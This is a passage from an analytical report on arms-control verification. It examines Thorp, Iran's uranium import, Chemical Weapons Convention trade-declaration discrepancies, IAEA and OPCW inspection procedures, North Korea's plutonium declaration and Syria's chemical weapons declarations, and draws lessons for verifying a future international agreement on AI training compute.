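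The accounts still played a large part in the discovery. The Department of Energy attributes the camera inspection to both the discrepancies in the material balance and the signs of leakage into a sump. According to Nuclear Engineering International's chronology, the high differences in April led staff to look up the old sump results. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* likewise traces the discovery to the accountancy calculations.

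The European Commission, which enforced nuclear accounting rules in the EU under the Euratom Treaty, formally warned the operator about its accounting and reporting at Sellafield, including Thorp, in *Decision 2006/626* (2006). The Commission did not find that any material had gone missing or been diverted. Accounts can reveal a real loss and still fall short of the standard outsiders need to rely on them.

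### Iran's unreported import

In 1991 Iran imported natural uranium from China in three chemical forms. *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, a report by the IAEA's Director General dated 6 June 2003, lists 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride, 400 kg of uranium tetrafluoride and 400 kg of uranium dioxide. Centrifuges enrich uranium hexafluoride as a gas, chemists can turn the tetrafluoride into hexafluoride or metal, and the dioxide is the usual material for reactor fuel. The report refers to China only as "the supplier State".

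Iran did not report the import. Its explanation in 2003 rested on the effective kilogram. For natural uranium, the number of effective kilograms is the weight of the uranium alone, without the fluorine or oxygen, multiplied by 0.0001. The three compounds contained roughly 1,330 kg of uranium:

1,330 × 0.0001 = 0.13 effective kilograms

Article 95 of Iran's safeguards agreement required advance notice only of imports above one effective kilogram, which for natural uranium means ten tonnes. Iran took this to mean that it did not have to report smaller imports. The IAEA replied that Article 34(c) applied the full set of procedures, including inventory change reports, to all uranium pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment. Article 95 only added a second duty for large shipments. Iran should therefore have reported the import when it took place and given the IAEA design information about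 the laboratory that received it.

In a statement to the IAEA's board that June, Iran (2003) called the dispute a subtle difference of interpretation over a small amount of material. It also asked whether anyone had reported the transfer of hundreds of kilograms of uranium in ammunition to Iraq. The IAEA agreed that the amount was not large, but said that 1.8 tonnes of these compounds was enough to matter for research and development. Iran's reading might pass for an honest mistake if it had left out only the import, but it had also failed to declare the laboratory and the experiments it did with the material. Still, the episode is a warning that when an agreement has two quantity floors, a state that wants to keep quiet can claim to have confused them. A compute agreement with one floor for advance notice and another for reporting would have to label each very clearly.

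China's duties in 1991 are harder to establish. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not bind China until it joined in 1992, and the IAEA's report on the import does not set out any other commitment. Even if China had promised to report exports above one effective kilogram, that promise would not have covered this shipment, which was about an eighth of that amount.

The import stayed hidden for about 12 years. According to the June report, the supplier confirmed the transfers only after the IAEA had asked repeatedly. The IAEA then raised the matter with Iran, which admitted the import during the Director General's visit on 21 and 22 February 2003 and confirmed it in a letter on 26 February. The report gives no reason for the IAEA's original enquiries. They may have begun with a record in the accounts, an intelligence tip or something else, so the case cannot count as a success for matching. It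 does show that a single late report from the supplier was enough to get Iran to disclose the import.

The timing complicates even that, because Iran was already under pressure to disclose. The visit followed press reports in August 2002 about secret nuclear sites, and Iran also used it to declare two enrichment plants at Natanz for the first time. But Iran kept hiding what it had done with some of the imported uranium, which suggests that it would not have volunteered the import without being confronted.

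### What the inspectors found in the cylinders

Iran sent the missing inventory change report on 15 April 2003. By then inspectors had started checking the material at the Tehran laboratory where Iran kept most of it. In March they noticed that a small cylinder of hexafluoride was lighter than Iran had declared, and Iran explained that 1.9 kg had escaped through leaking valves on two small cylinders. In August, in a second report under the same title, the IAEA recorded a fuller explanation, that the gas might have evaporated because the storage area reached 55°C in summer. Inspectors took samples where the cylinders had stood to check this.

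Iran had insisted that it had never used nuclear material to test its centrifuges. On 21 October it wrote to the IAEA to admit that it had tested centrifuges with hexafluoride at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iranian officials then explained that the tests had used the missing 1.9 kg, and the IAEA concluded in its November report that the story about the valves had been an attempt at concealment.

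By the usual measures, this discrepancy was trivial. It amounted to 0.19% of the declared hexafluoride and about 9 grams of uranium-235, while the US rule for low-enriched uranium applies only to differences of 500 grams or more. Inspectors noticed it because they weighed separate cylinders, each of which should have held a known amount. A discrepancy threshold based on how much material would be dangerous is sensible for sorting honest measurement errors in bulk material, but it would have missed this sign of secret centrifuge tests.

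The missing gas was only one of the things that exposed the tests. In August inspectors took swipe samples at the Kalaye workshop, which revealed particles of enriched uranium that were not from Iran's declared stock. In September the IAEA's board gave Iran until the end of October to correct its failures. The reports do not show how much each of these contributed to the confession.

Checks on the rest of the import exposed a false entry in Iran's records. Iran had turned most of the tetrafluoride into uranium metal, and a sample from the laboratory contained depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Iran's declared inventory did not include this material. Iran then admitted that it had made tetrafluoride in the 1990s from depleted uranium dioxide imported in 1977, which it had earlier written off as lost during processing. Matching records of the original shipment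 would not have caught this, because the false entry concerned what happened after the material arrived. Iran had also used part of the imported natural dioxide in experiments and dumped some of the waste near Qom, where inspectors could no longer verify it.

### How long detection took

At Thorp, more than six months passed between the August sump sample and the 3% result, mainly because the operator calculated its figures campaign by campaign. Staff took another four weeks to accept that the loss might be real, then six more days to find the liquor. More frequent balances could have shortened the first delay, and a compulsory physical check could have shortened the second. The length of the reporting period would matter a great deal for AI, because a developer could finish a 100-day training run before an agency on Thorp's timetable had compared its first pair of figures.

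In Iran's case, nearly all of the 12 years passed before the IAEA had a confirmed report of the transfer from either side. Faster reporting would not have shortened the delay, because neither state was reporting the transfer. Once the supplier had confirmed it and Iran had admitted it, inspectors were weighing cylinders within weeks. They needed another seven months to learn where 1.9 kg of gas had gone, even though they had access to most of the material. Computation leaves no material to weigh, so an agency that learned of an undeclared training site years later would depend on whatever chips and records were still there.

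## Import and export declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The usual problem in chemical trade declarations is that the exporting and importing governments report different figures, whereas neither government reported Iran's uranium import. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, compares the two governments' figures every year, and they don't match for about 70% of the larger flows. The OPCW's data are closer than nuclear accounts to what an AI agency would probably receive, because each government compiles many companies' returns into a single national figure.

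### What governments declare

The Convention sorts the chemicals it controls into three schedules. Schedule 1 holds chemical weapons such as sarin and sulfur mustard, along with their closest precursors, which have hardly any other use. Schedule 2 includes chemicals with modest commercial markets, such as certain flame retardants. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as triethanolamine, which is used in detergents and cosmetics but can also be turned into a blister agent.

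By 31 March each year, member states with anything to declare must send the OPCW a declaration on the previous calendar year. For Schedules 2 and 3 it includes "aggregate national data", which the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* explains. The government adds up the shipments of every company and trader on its territory. It then declares how much of each chemical the country imported and exported, in total and by partner country, without listing individual shipments.

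Small quantities are exempt. The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) gives the annual totals above which a state must declare its imports or exports of a chemical:

| Chemical | Annual threshold |
|---|---|
| Schedule 2, Part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg |
| Other chemicals in Schedule 2, Part A | 100 kg |
| Schedule 2, Part B | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes |

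The asterisk marks one chemical, the incapacitating agent BZ. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), nobody trades Part A chemicals in declarable quantities, so in practice only the last two rows matter.

Decision C-7/DEC.14, which the member states adopted in October 2002, sets out how to apply these thresholds. A government must compare the threshold with the national total for each chemical, not with each company's trade. If the total is above the threshold, the government declares the trade country by country. Where the amount for one country is below the threshold, it may write "<30 tonnes" instead of the exact amount.

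### When a mismatch counts

The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, compares the two governments' figures for each chemical. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) describes two kinds of transfer discrepancy: one state declares trade above the threshold and its partner declares none, or both declare the trade but their figures differ by more than the threshold.

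The same number thus serves as both the reporting floor and the discrepancy threshold, regardless of how much the two countries trade. If an exporter declares 5,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and the importer declares 5,031, the Secretariat asks about the 31-tonne difference, even though it is only 0.6% of the trade. If the exporter declares 59 tonnes and the importer 30, the difference is about half the exporter's figure, but at 29 tonnes it is too small for the Secretariat to ask about. The American nuclear rules include a statistical test to prevent inquiries like the first one, but the chemical rules do not.

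The threshold also applies separately to each pair of countries. An importer that understated its purchases from each of ten suppliers by 29 tonnes would understate its total by 290 tonnes without receiving a query. The procedure has nothing like the six-month sum in the American nuclear rules.

Entries without a number cause a further difficulty, which the OPCW illustrates with two imaginary states and two Schedule 3 chemicals:

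| Chemical | A's declared exports to B | B's declared imports from A | Difference | Does the Secretariat ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyldiethanolamine | 55 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 35 tonnes | Yes |
| Triethanolamine | "<30 tonnes" | 32 tonnes | Cannot be calculated | No |

State A's records show 11 tonnes of triethanolamine, but the Secretariat sees only "<30". When A looks into the first discrepancy, it finds that it recorded 20 tonnes of triethanolamine as methyldiethanolamine. It actually exported 35 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine and 31 tonnes of triethanolamine, which leaves differences of 15 tonnes and 1 tonne, both below the threshold. A has to correct its methyldiethanolamine figure and declare the 31 tonnes of triethanolamine, which is above the floor. The 15-tonne difference remains unexplained, and neither state has to explain it.

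An entry of "<30" tonnes is a nuisance when matching declarations, but it would do more harm when summing them, because it gives an agency no exact figure to add. Ten such entries could mean almost nothing or nearly 300 tonnes. An AI agreement that let host states write "below 10^24 FLOP" would put the same uncertainty into every training-run total.

### How often the figures disagree

The discrepancy rate has hardly changed in the years for which the Stimson Center and the OPCW give figures. The figures for 2019 come from the Stimson Center, those for 2022 from OPCW's report on its work in 2023, and those for 2023 from the following year's report, OPCW (2025):

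| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | With a discrepancy | Share of those above the threshold | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71.1% | 92 |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 70.9% | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70.3% | 89 |

The report on 2025, which should include the 2024 trade figures, was due at the member states' annual conference. The conference opened in The Hague on 23 November 2026, according to the Times of Oman's *Oman participates in Conference of States Parties* (2026).

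A "transfer" in this table appears to mean a year's trade in one chemical between two countries, since that is the most detailed figure governments declare. It may combine dozens of shipments, and an error in any of them can make the two countries' figures disagree. The OPCW takes these counts from the annual declarations and does not report how many discrepancies its follow-up later resolves, so the 70% of transfers on which declarations disagree may include some that were reconciled within a year.

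Some discrepancies come from late or missing declarations. In 2024, 76 of the 102 states that sent declarations met the deadline. In 2025, 21 states with something to declare missed it (OPCW 2026). Until a state submits its declaration, all of its trade above the threshold is unmatched.

The declarations for 2023 showed 124 states trading in Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 102 states had declared anything. At least 22 states therefore appear only in their partners' figures. Many of them probably imported less than 30 tonnes and had no duty to declare, but the OPCW cannot easily distinguish them from states that failed to make a required declaration.

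### The Schedule 1 contrast

Transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals follow a stricter rule. Both governments must notify the Secretariat at least 30 days before a transfer and include it in their annual declarations. For 2023, 17 states declared 29 of these transfers, and both sides had notified and declared 28 of them. For 2022, both sides had done so for nine out of ten. The one exception in each year was a transfer that only the receiving state had reported.

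The two sets of figures do not measure quite the same thing, so they do not establish that individual notices solve the problem. For Schedule 1, the OPCW counts only whether both governments reported a transfer, while for the other schedules it also tests whether they reported the same quantity. Two governments could in principle give different weights for a Schedule 1 transfer and still be among the 28.

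Volume is another possible explanation. There were only 29 Schedule 1 transfers worldwide in 2023, few enough to follow up easily by telephone. That year, 59 states traded about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals, and 124 states traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals.

Only 28 declared facilities in 24 countries handle Schedule 1 chemicals, and their governments know them all. However, a wholesaler who trades triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, may never have heard of the Convention.

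The available evidence is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Schedule 1 transfers nearly tripled between 2022 and 2023, to 29, and the match rate did not fall. This is slight evidence against the explanation that matching works because there are few transfers, though 29 is still very few. The IAEA has had difficulty matching hundreds of thousands of individually reported nuclear transfers, which supports that explanation. Small numbers and familiar traders probably account for much of Schedule 1's success.

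Individual notices have one advantage at any volume, because a missing report can be tied to a particular shipment and date. An AI agency could require such notices only for training runs near the compute limit and accept annual totals for the rest.

### Why two honest declarations differ

The OPCW describes drafting errors as one of the most frequent causes of discrepancies. A clerk may enter litres or tonnes instead of kilograms. "1,500 tonnes" can mean either one and a half tonnes or one thousand five hundred, depending on whether a country uses the comma as a decimal mark. In one of the handbook's examples, one country declares an export of 60 tonnes and the other declares an import of 60,000 tonnes.

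Such an error is obvious when the figure is compared with a second one, but it may go unnoticed in a sum. A government that declared 15,000 kg as 15,000 tonnes would raise the world total for Schedule 3 by less than 3%. FLOP totals seem just as vulnerable, because people write them as powers of ten and a tenfold error, such as 10^25 for 10^24, changes only one character.

Declarants also commonly misidentify chemicals. Dimethyl phosphite and diethyl phosphite, for example, are different Schedule 3 chemicals. If the exporter declares 40 tonnes of one and the importer declares 40 tonnes of the other, the Secretariat records two discrepancies for a single delivery. Chemists use registry numbers to avoid such confusion, but some of the numbers are similar, such as 10025-87-3 for phosphorus oxychloride and 10025-67-9 for sulfur monochloride.

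Shipments at the end of the year produce a discrepancy even when nobody has made a mistake. If 60 tonnes leave port in December 2019 and arrive in January 2020, the exporter declares them for 2019 and the importer for 2020. The figures disagree in both years, and the reason becomes clear only when someone compares the two years. Training runs would often span a reporting date too. A better rule would have both states report each run as a whole, or at least divide it at the same moment.

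Mixtures cause trouble because states can defensibly describe them in several ways. One widely traded flame retardant is a mixture of two Schedule 2 chemicals and has its own registry number. In the OPCW's example, the exporter declares 58 tonnes of the mixture, while the importer declares 22.6 tonnes of one ingredient and 35.4 tonnes of the other. The importer's figures also total 58 tonnes, but the Secretariat's comparison shows three discrepancies.

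Declarations can also differ because states apply different concentration limits. States need not declare a mixture that contains 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or of a chemical in Part B of Schedule 2, but they may set a stricter national limit. In another example, the exporting state's limit is 10% and the importing state's is 30%. The exporting state declares 25.8 tonnes and the importing state declares 21 tonnes of the same chemical. Both declarations follow the rules, but the 4.8-tonne difference is well above the one-tonne threshold. The same could happen with training compute, since the European and Californian counting rules already differ.

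Then there are the states that apply the threshold to each company. The OPCW's example concerns a Schedule 2 chemical with a threshold of one tonne. State A declares exports of 1.2 tonnes to state B, and B declares imports of 2.6 tonnes, a discrepancy of 1.4 tonnes. Both governments ask a company to report only if its own trade reaches one tonne. Suppose that one company in A sells 1.2 tonnes and two others sell 0.7 tonnes each, all to a single buyer in B. The two smaller sellers stay silent, and the buyer reports the full amount:

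1.2 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.6 tonnes

The discrepancy appears only because the buyer is large. If each of the two smaller sellers had supplied a separate small buyer, neither government would have known of those sales, and both would have declared 1.2 tonnes. The figures would have matched, but both would have omitted 1.4 tonnes. The 2002 decision requires governments to add up all their companies' trade for this reason. Paired compute declarations would likewise miss small data centres if the host and home states' reporting thresholds both excluded them.

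Transit can make it unclear which countries traded with each other. Suppose X ships 60 tonnes of triethanolamine to a port in Y, and a trader there sends it on to Z. X declares an export to Y, and Z declares an import from Y. Y declares nothing, perhaps because the chemical stayed in a free zone and never went through customs. The Secretariat then has two discrepancies, and Y's government may not have known about the trade. A cloud company that rents computers in one country and resells the time to a developer in another could likewise leave the country hosting the computers unaware of the sale.

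A second decision, C-13/DEC.4 of December 2008, addresses this with guidelines based on the chemical's physical movement. The importer should name the country that dispatched the chemical, and the exporter should name the final destination. Neither should name the country that sent the invoice or one that the goods passed through. A compute agreement could likewise count compute by where the chips ran, regardless of who paid for them.

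Governments also sometimes count a shipment twice, because both the trader who imports a chemical and the factory that buys it from the trader report the import. Some governments take their figures from import licences, though companies often apply for more than they buy. Both practices make a national total too high, and the error shows up when the total is compared with the exporter's figure.

One mistake can create two or three discrepancies, so the 567 discrepancies for 2023 probably had fewer than 567 separate causes. The count measures how much disagreement the Secretariat has to deal with, but it somewhat overstates how often governments make mistakes.

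### The Secretariat's letter and the reply

Once a year the Secretariat writes to each state that has discrepancies. The letter contains a table listing the chemical, the two countries and the quantity each declared, with a blank where one side declared nothing. Each government sees only its own discrepancies. This protects commercial secrets, but it means that only the Secretariat can see patterns across several countries.

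The handbook suggests eight steps for finding the cause. A government first checks the letter against its declaration, letters from earlier years and the records behind its totals. It then consults customs data and the companies. If the cause is still unclear, it contacts the other government. If trade still seems to be missing, it looks for traders it does not know about. In every case, it reports back to the Secretariat.

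Confidentiality makes it hard for governments to discuss discrepancies with each other. Some states' laws forbid them to share transfer data, and others classify it so highly that their partners can barely process it on a computer. A careless e-mail can breach the Convention's confidentiality rules by disclosing the other country's figures. The Secretariat therefore gives each discrepancy an identification key, which lets two governments discuss it without naming the chemical or each other. It also runs a secure exchange system, which it used to send discrepancy letters to 44 states in 2025, according to OPCW (2026). AI developers would presumably be at least as protective of their training data and methods as chemical companies are of their customers, so an AI agency would need something like these keys from the start.

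States answer on a coded form. They choose a cause from a list and enter the quantity it explains, and their choice determines what happens to the declarations:

| Cause the state selects | What follows |
|---|---|
| Drafting error, misidentified chemical or wrong quantity | The Secretariat amends the state's declaration |
| No declaration made | The state must send the missing declaration |
| Shipment at the end of the year | Both declarations stand, and the Secretariat deducts the quantity from the discrepancies in both years |
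| Stricter national limit on concentration | Both declarations stand |
| National weight threshold | Both declarations stand |
| Not identified | The state confirms its figure, and both declarations stand |
| Other | The state may or may not have to amend its declaration |

The fifth row covers the example of 1.2 and 2.6 tonnes. State A's method conflicts with the 2002 decision, but the OPCW puts the case among those that need no amendment. The states have explained the discrepancy, but the wrong figure remains on file. That is acceptable for a body that only checks for wrongdoing, but an agency calculating a total would have to decide whether to add 1.2 or 2.6.

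A government answers "not identified" when it has checked its data, found no error and has nothing to add. If its partner gives the same answer, two governments have confirmed incompatible figures, and the form provides no further step. Unlike the IAEA at a bulk plant, the Secretariat has no measurement of its own to show which figure is right. OPCW inspectors also have no routine way to check a company that only buys and sells, because routine inspections go to declared sites and, according to the handbook, a plant site that only imports or exports a Schedule 2 chemical is not declarable. The Convention allows a state to demand a challenge inspection of another, but none did so in 2024.

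### Two decades of attempted remedies

The member states have long known about the problem. The decisions of 2002 and 2008 set out how to add up national trade and which country to name. In 2013 a review conference noted that discrepancies were continuing, and in 2016 the annual conference asked for more focused attention to them.

The Secretariat then examined the explanations governments had given for their 2015 discrepancies and found that the most common causes were differences in how states applied the agreed decisions and in how they collected their data. Its 2017 survey asked governments about both, including whether they had implemented the 2008 decision, which was by then more than eight years old. Governments that had not were asked when they would, and the answer options included "Later" and "Not known".

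Customs codes looked like a more practical remedy. Customs officers around the world classify goods using a shared system of six-digit codes. Before 2017, phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics, shared a code with six other scheduled chemicals. Since January 2017, nearly all of the 33 most traded scheduled chemicals have had their own codes. Two of the 33, ethyldiethanolamine and methyldiethanolamine, still share a code, and the handbook cites them as an example of how a discrepancy can arise.

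The codes were in force for all three years in the table, when the rate was still about 70%. The Stimson Center describes the rates in earlier declarations as consistent with the 2019 rate, so there is no sign of a marked improvement after the codes were introduced. One reason may be that codes help only governments that use customs data, and some rely on company reports or do not give customs officials a mandate to share what they know. Codes also do not address year-end shipments or per-company thresholds. The flame retardant and its two ingredients now have separate codes, but these do not settle which of the three a government should declare.

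A deeper reason is that the rules let states keep stricter limits at home, so some pairs of correct declarations will differ every year. Other causes recur as new traders enter the market and experienced staff leave. Officials are still working on the problem, and best practice on discrepancies and the role of customs were among the main topics of a November 2024 meeting of 200 participants from 128 member states (OPCW, 2025). But better follow-up will not lower the mismatch rate, because the rate is measured before follow-up begins. To lower it, governments would have to collect the same data in the same way before they declare anything.

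### Clerical errors and the background rate

The known causes of these discrepancies are overwhelmingly routine. The Secretariat's review put differing national rules and methods of data collection ahead of simple clerical errors. A 70% discrepancy rate is therefore not evidence that 70% of the trade is suspect.

However, the evidence for this view comes from the governments themselves. The Secretariat reviewed the causes that states had reported, and a state that had diverted chemicals to a weapons programme would be unlikely to report that. It could choose "drafting error" instead. If a government says that it mistook an unscheduled chemical for a scheduled one, or the reverse, the information on the reply form is enough to amend the declaration under the OPCW's guidance.

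When discrepancies are common, a serious one is also harder to notice. If one of the 567 discrepancies for 2023 concealed a diversion, the Secretariat might have seen only that the exporter declared 40 tonnes and the importer declared nothing. A trader who doesn't know the rules, a free port or a late declaration produces the same mismatch. The Stimson Center says more generally that discrepancies hamper the tracking of trade in these chemicals. Staff at Thorp explained away a handful of alarming figures, whereas the Secretariat faces hundreds of discrepancies a year, nearly all of which probably do have an innocent explanation.

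The comparison can still be useful, because innocent causes often leave traces. A shipment at the end of the year creates a discrepancy that reverses in the next year's figures, a misidentified chemical tends to produce a second discrepancy of the same size, and confused units make the two quantities differ by a factor of a thousand. The Secretariat could set these cases aside and concentrate on the rest, especially large one-sided entries that recur between the same two countries and end each time in "not identified". The size of that remainder would be far more informative about the system than the 70% figure, but the OPCW's annual reports do not give it.

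## When a discrepancy leads to an inspection: North Korea and Syria

The OPCW's reply form has no next step when two governments both answer "not identified", but under the Chemical Weapons Convention any member state may demand an inspection of another. The IAEA can also ask for inspections beyond its routine ones. Both powers have hardly ever been used, and there is no public record of a mismatch between an exporter's and an importer's figures leading to either kind of inspection. The closest case is Iran's unreported uranium, but nobody outside the IAEA knows what prompted its first enquiries. In North Korea and Syria, where the agencies did the most to challenge a false declaration, the evidence came mainly from samples, documents and satellite pictures.

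### The IAEA's steps

When declarations don't match, the IAEA first asks the state to explain. Under INFCIRC/153, a state must clarify any report it has sent if the IAEA asks, though the model agreement sets no fixed deadline for the answer. The state must also send a special report without delay if it believes it may have lost more nuclear material than an agreed limit, or if a seal or barrier has changed unexpectedly so that someone could have removed material.

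Paragraph 73 allows the IAEA to make a special inspection either to check a special report or because it considers the information it has from the state, including the state's explanations, "not adequate" for it to do its job. The second ground is broad because the IAEA does not have to show that anything is missing. Inspectors on a special inspection can also enter places that routine inspectors have no right to enter. In February 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA's Board of Governors confirmed that these include sites the state has never declared.

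Gaining access is harder. The IAEA and the state must first consult, and access to additional places requires the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the dispute goes to the Board. The Board can declare the inspection "essential and urgent" and call on the state to allow it at once, even if the state has asked for arbitration. If the state still refuses, the Board may find that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, and report this to the UN Security Council. The Board can cut off technical assistance itself, but suspending a state's membership rights requires the Board's recommendation and a two-thirds majority of the General Conference, which includes all IAEA members. Binding sanctions require the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them.

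The IAEA has rarely resorted to special inspections. Romania invited one in 1992 to clear up plutonium work by its former communist government. North Korea refused one the next year. Syria blocked follow-up visits concerning a building that Israel had bombed in 2007 and that the IAEA judged was very likely a reactor. The agency reported the matter to the Security Council in 2011 but never demanded a special inspection. The Additional Protocol has since given the IAEA a less confrontational option in the states that accept it. Inspectors can visit certain places at 24 hours' notice to resolve an inconsistency, normally after the state has had a chance to explain it.

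### Clarification and challenge under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Convention, governments, rather than the agency, start the process. A state that doubts another's compliance can ask it directly for clarification, and the other state must answer within 10 days. The doubting state can also ask through the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The Council forwards the question within 24 hours, and the same 10-day deadline applies. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the doubting state can ask for more, and the Council can have a group of experts examine the evidence. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, the state can request a special session of all the members.

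These deadlines do not apply to the annual discrepancy letters, which the Secretariat sends as part of its ordinary work. An exporter that could not reconcile its figures with an importer's could trigger the 10-day deadline itself, but it would have to raise the bookkeeping discrepancy as a question about compliance with a weapons ban.

A state may also skip clarification and request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote, within 12 hours of receiving the request, that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. With 41 members that takes 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if at least 11 members don't vote to stop it. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state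 takes part in the vote.

| | IAEA special inspection | Chemical challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The IAEA | Any member state, but not the Secretariat |
| Must the state get a chance to explain first? | Yes | No |
| What happens if nobody votes | It needs the state's agreement | It goes ahead |
| Known uses | Romania, by invitation; North Korea, which refused | None |

On paper, the chemical procedure is much stronger than the nuclear one. It still gives the inspected state some time to hide evidence, because inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before they can enter the site. They can watch vehicles leaving in the meantime, which would help them catch the removal of nerve agent drums but would do little to stop an operator from deleting a data centre's logs.

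No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. The likely reasons are political. A government that requests one must publicly accuse another state and may have to reveal intelligence to support the accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence, and it may retaliate with a request of its own. Nobody can tell how much the threat of an inspection alone has deterred cheating.

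The OPCW leaves the trigger to governments, which limited its response in 2026 when members exchanged allegations about chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) called the allegations a serious concern, but said the Secretariat had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action and had "no authority to act on its own initiative". An AI agency with the same rule could hold two irreconcilable declarations and have to wait for a government to complain. An automatic check, like the one that would have helped at Thorp, would also spare governments from having to accuse each other.

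Routine inspections take place whether or not there is a discrepancy. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 200 inspections of industrial sites. In 108 of them the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations, and 11 raised issues that needed further attention. Errors in declarations sent three more inspection teams to plants that were not subject to inspection. Most of these sites were ordinary chemical factories whose operators had no reason to hide anything, which suggests that inspectors visiting data centres should expect incomplete paperwork at about half of them.

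### North Korea's 90 grams

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month it sent the IAEA its first inventory, which listed about 90 grams of plutonium, or about 1% of a significant quantity. North Korea said it had separated this plutonium in 1990, in a single experiment on damaged fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon.

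Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant with cloths and sent the cloths to laboratories abroad, along with samples of plutonium and waste. The laboratories could date the separation because freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, but one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241, after two years about 10 and after three years about 16. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but it had declared only one campaign.

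A second test compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of heavier isotopes in its plutonium. Traces of plutonium left in the waste should therefore have the same isotope mix as the plutonium separated from the same fuel. At Yongbyon the mixes differed, which meant that the plutonium and the waste had come from different fuel and that the matching batches of each had to be somewhere else.

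Neither test could show how much plutonium was missing. It might have been grams or kilograms, and American intelligence later judged that North Korea could have had enough for one or two bombs. The best way to narrow the range was to sample the missing waste. American satellite images showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores, one of which the North Koreans seemed to have covered with earth. North Korea said both were military sites unrelated to its nuclear work.

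On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, requested a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused. The Board saw the satellite pictures at a closed meeting, and on 25 February it called on North Korea to let the inspectors in and told Blix to report back within a month. On 12 March North Korea gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal. On 1 April the Board found, by 28 votes to 2, that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement and that the IAEA could not verify that no material had been diverted. The Board referred the matter to the Security Council.

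Under the rule, the Board had to decide only whether the IAEA was able to verify North Korea's declaration, and the IAEA cannot do that when a state keeps inspectors away from the evidence. The Board did not need to find, and did not find, that North Korea had built a bomb or had a particular amount of undeclared plutonium.

This was a comparison between a declaration and a measurement. North Korea had made the plutonium domestically from its own fuel, so no other country had a figure to compare with the 90 grams. Even a well-run system for matching two states' declarations would not have revealed the discrepancy. The same applies when a developer trains a model within one country. Unlike plutonium, computation carries no record of its own age and origin, so an AI agency would have to arrange for one in advance.

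In May 1993 the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the treaty but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect. The following spring it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history, which destroyed the other main source of evidence. The Board then cut off most technical assistance, and North Korea left the IAEA. In October 1994 the United States agreed to a deal that froze the plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal put off full verification of the 1992 inventory for years, and inspectors never got their special inspection of the two sites. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

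The freeze was valuable because it stopped known plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. The US government judged, defensibly, that limiting future production mattered more than accounting for past production. But it had wider interests than the IAEA, which could not have insisted on its inspection without US support.

### Twenty amendments from Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. According to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), it joined under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes. Syria declared a stockpile, which other countries removed and destroyed, and the OPCW eventually verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

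The Secretariat doubted that Syria's declaration was complete. In 2014 it set up a Declaration Assessment Team, which compared the declaration with samples, interviews and documents and raised each gap as an "outstanding issue". By the end of 2024, according to the OPCW, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved 7, leaving 19 open. Syria had amended its initial declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities, activities involving six chemical warfare agents and a substantial quantity of munitions.

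The questions led a government that wanted to conceal its programme to admit to large parts of it. Yet every amendment was evidence that the previous version of the declaration had been false, and even after the twentieth the Secretariat could not call it accurate and complete. A state can answer the questions for which inspectors already have evidence and keep quiet about the rest. The number of closed questions then measures how much the inspectors have found out, which may be a small part of the programme.

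From 2021, Syria also refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert. The OPCW would not send the team without its expert, so the consultations in Damascus stalled. Another OPCW team, which investigated who had carried out chemical attacks, could not enter Syria or speak to its officials in 2024.

This happened even though inspectors had unusually strong rights on paper. The decisions that accompanied Syria's entry allowed them to visit any site that a member state identified as part of the programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. From 2016 the Secretariat also had a mandate to inspect two sites belonging to Syria's military research centre twice a year, with "full and unfettered access" to every room. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of these sites, Barzah. They raised the finding again six years later, during their eleventh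 round of inspections, but Syria gave them no new technical information. Even with access to the building and a laboratory result, they could not close the issue without an explanation that only Syria could give.

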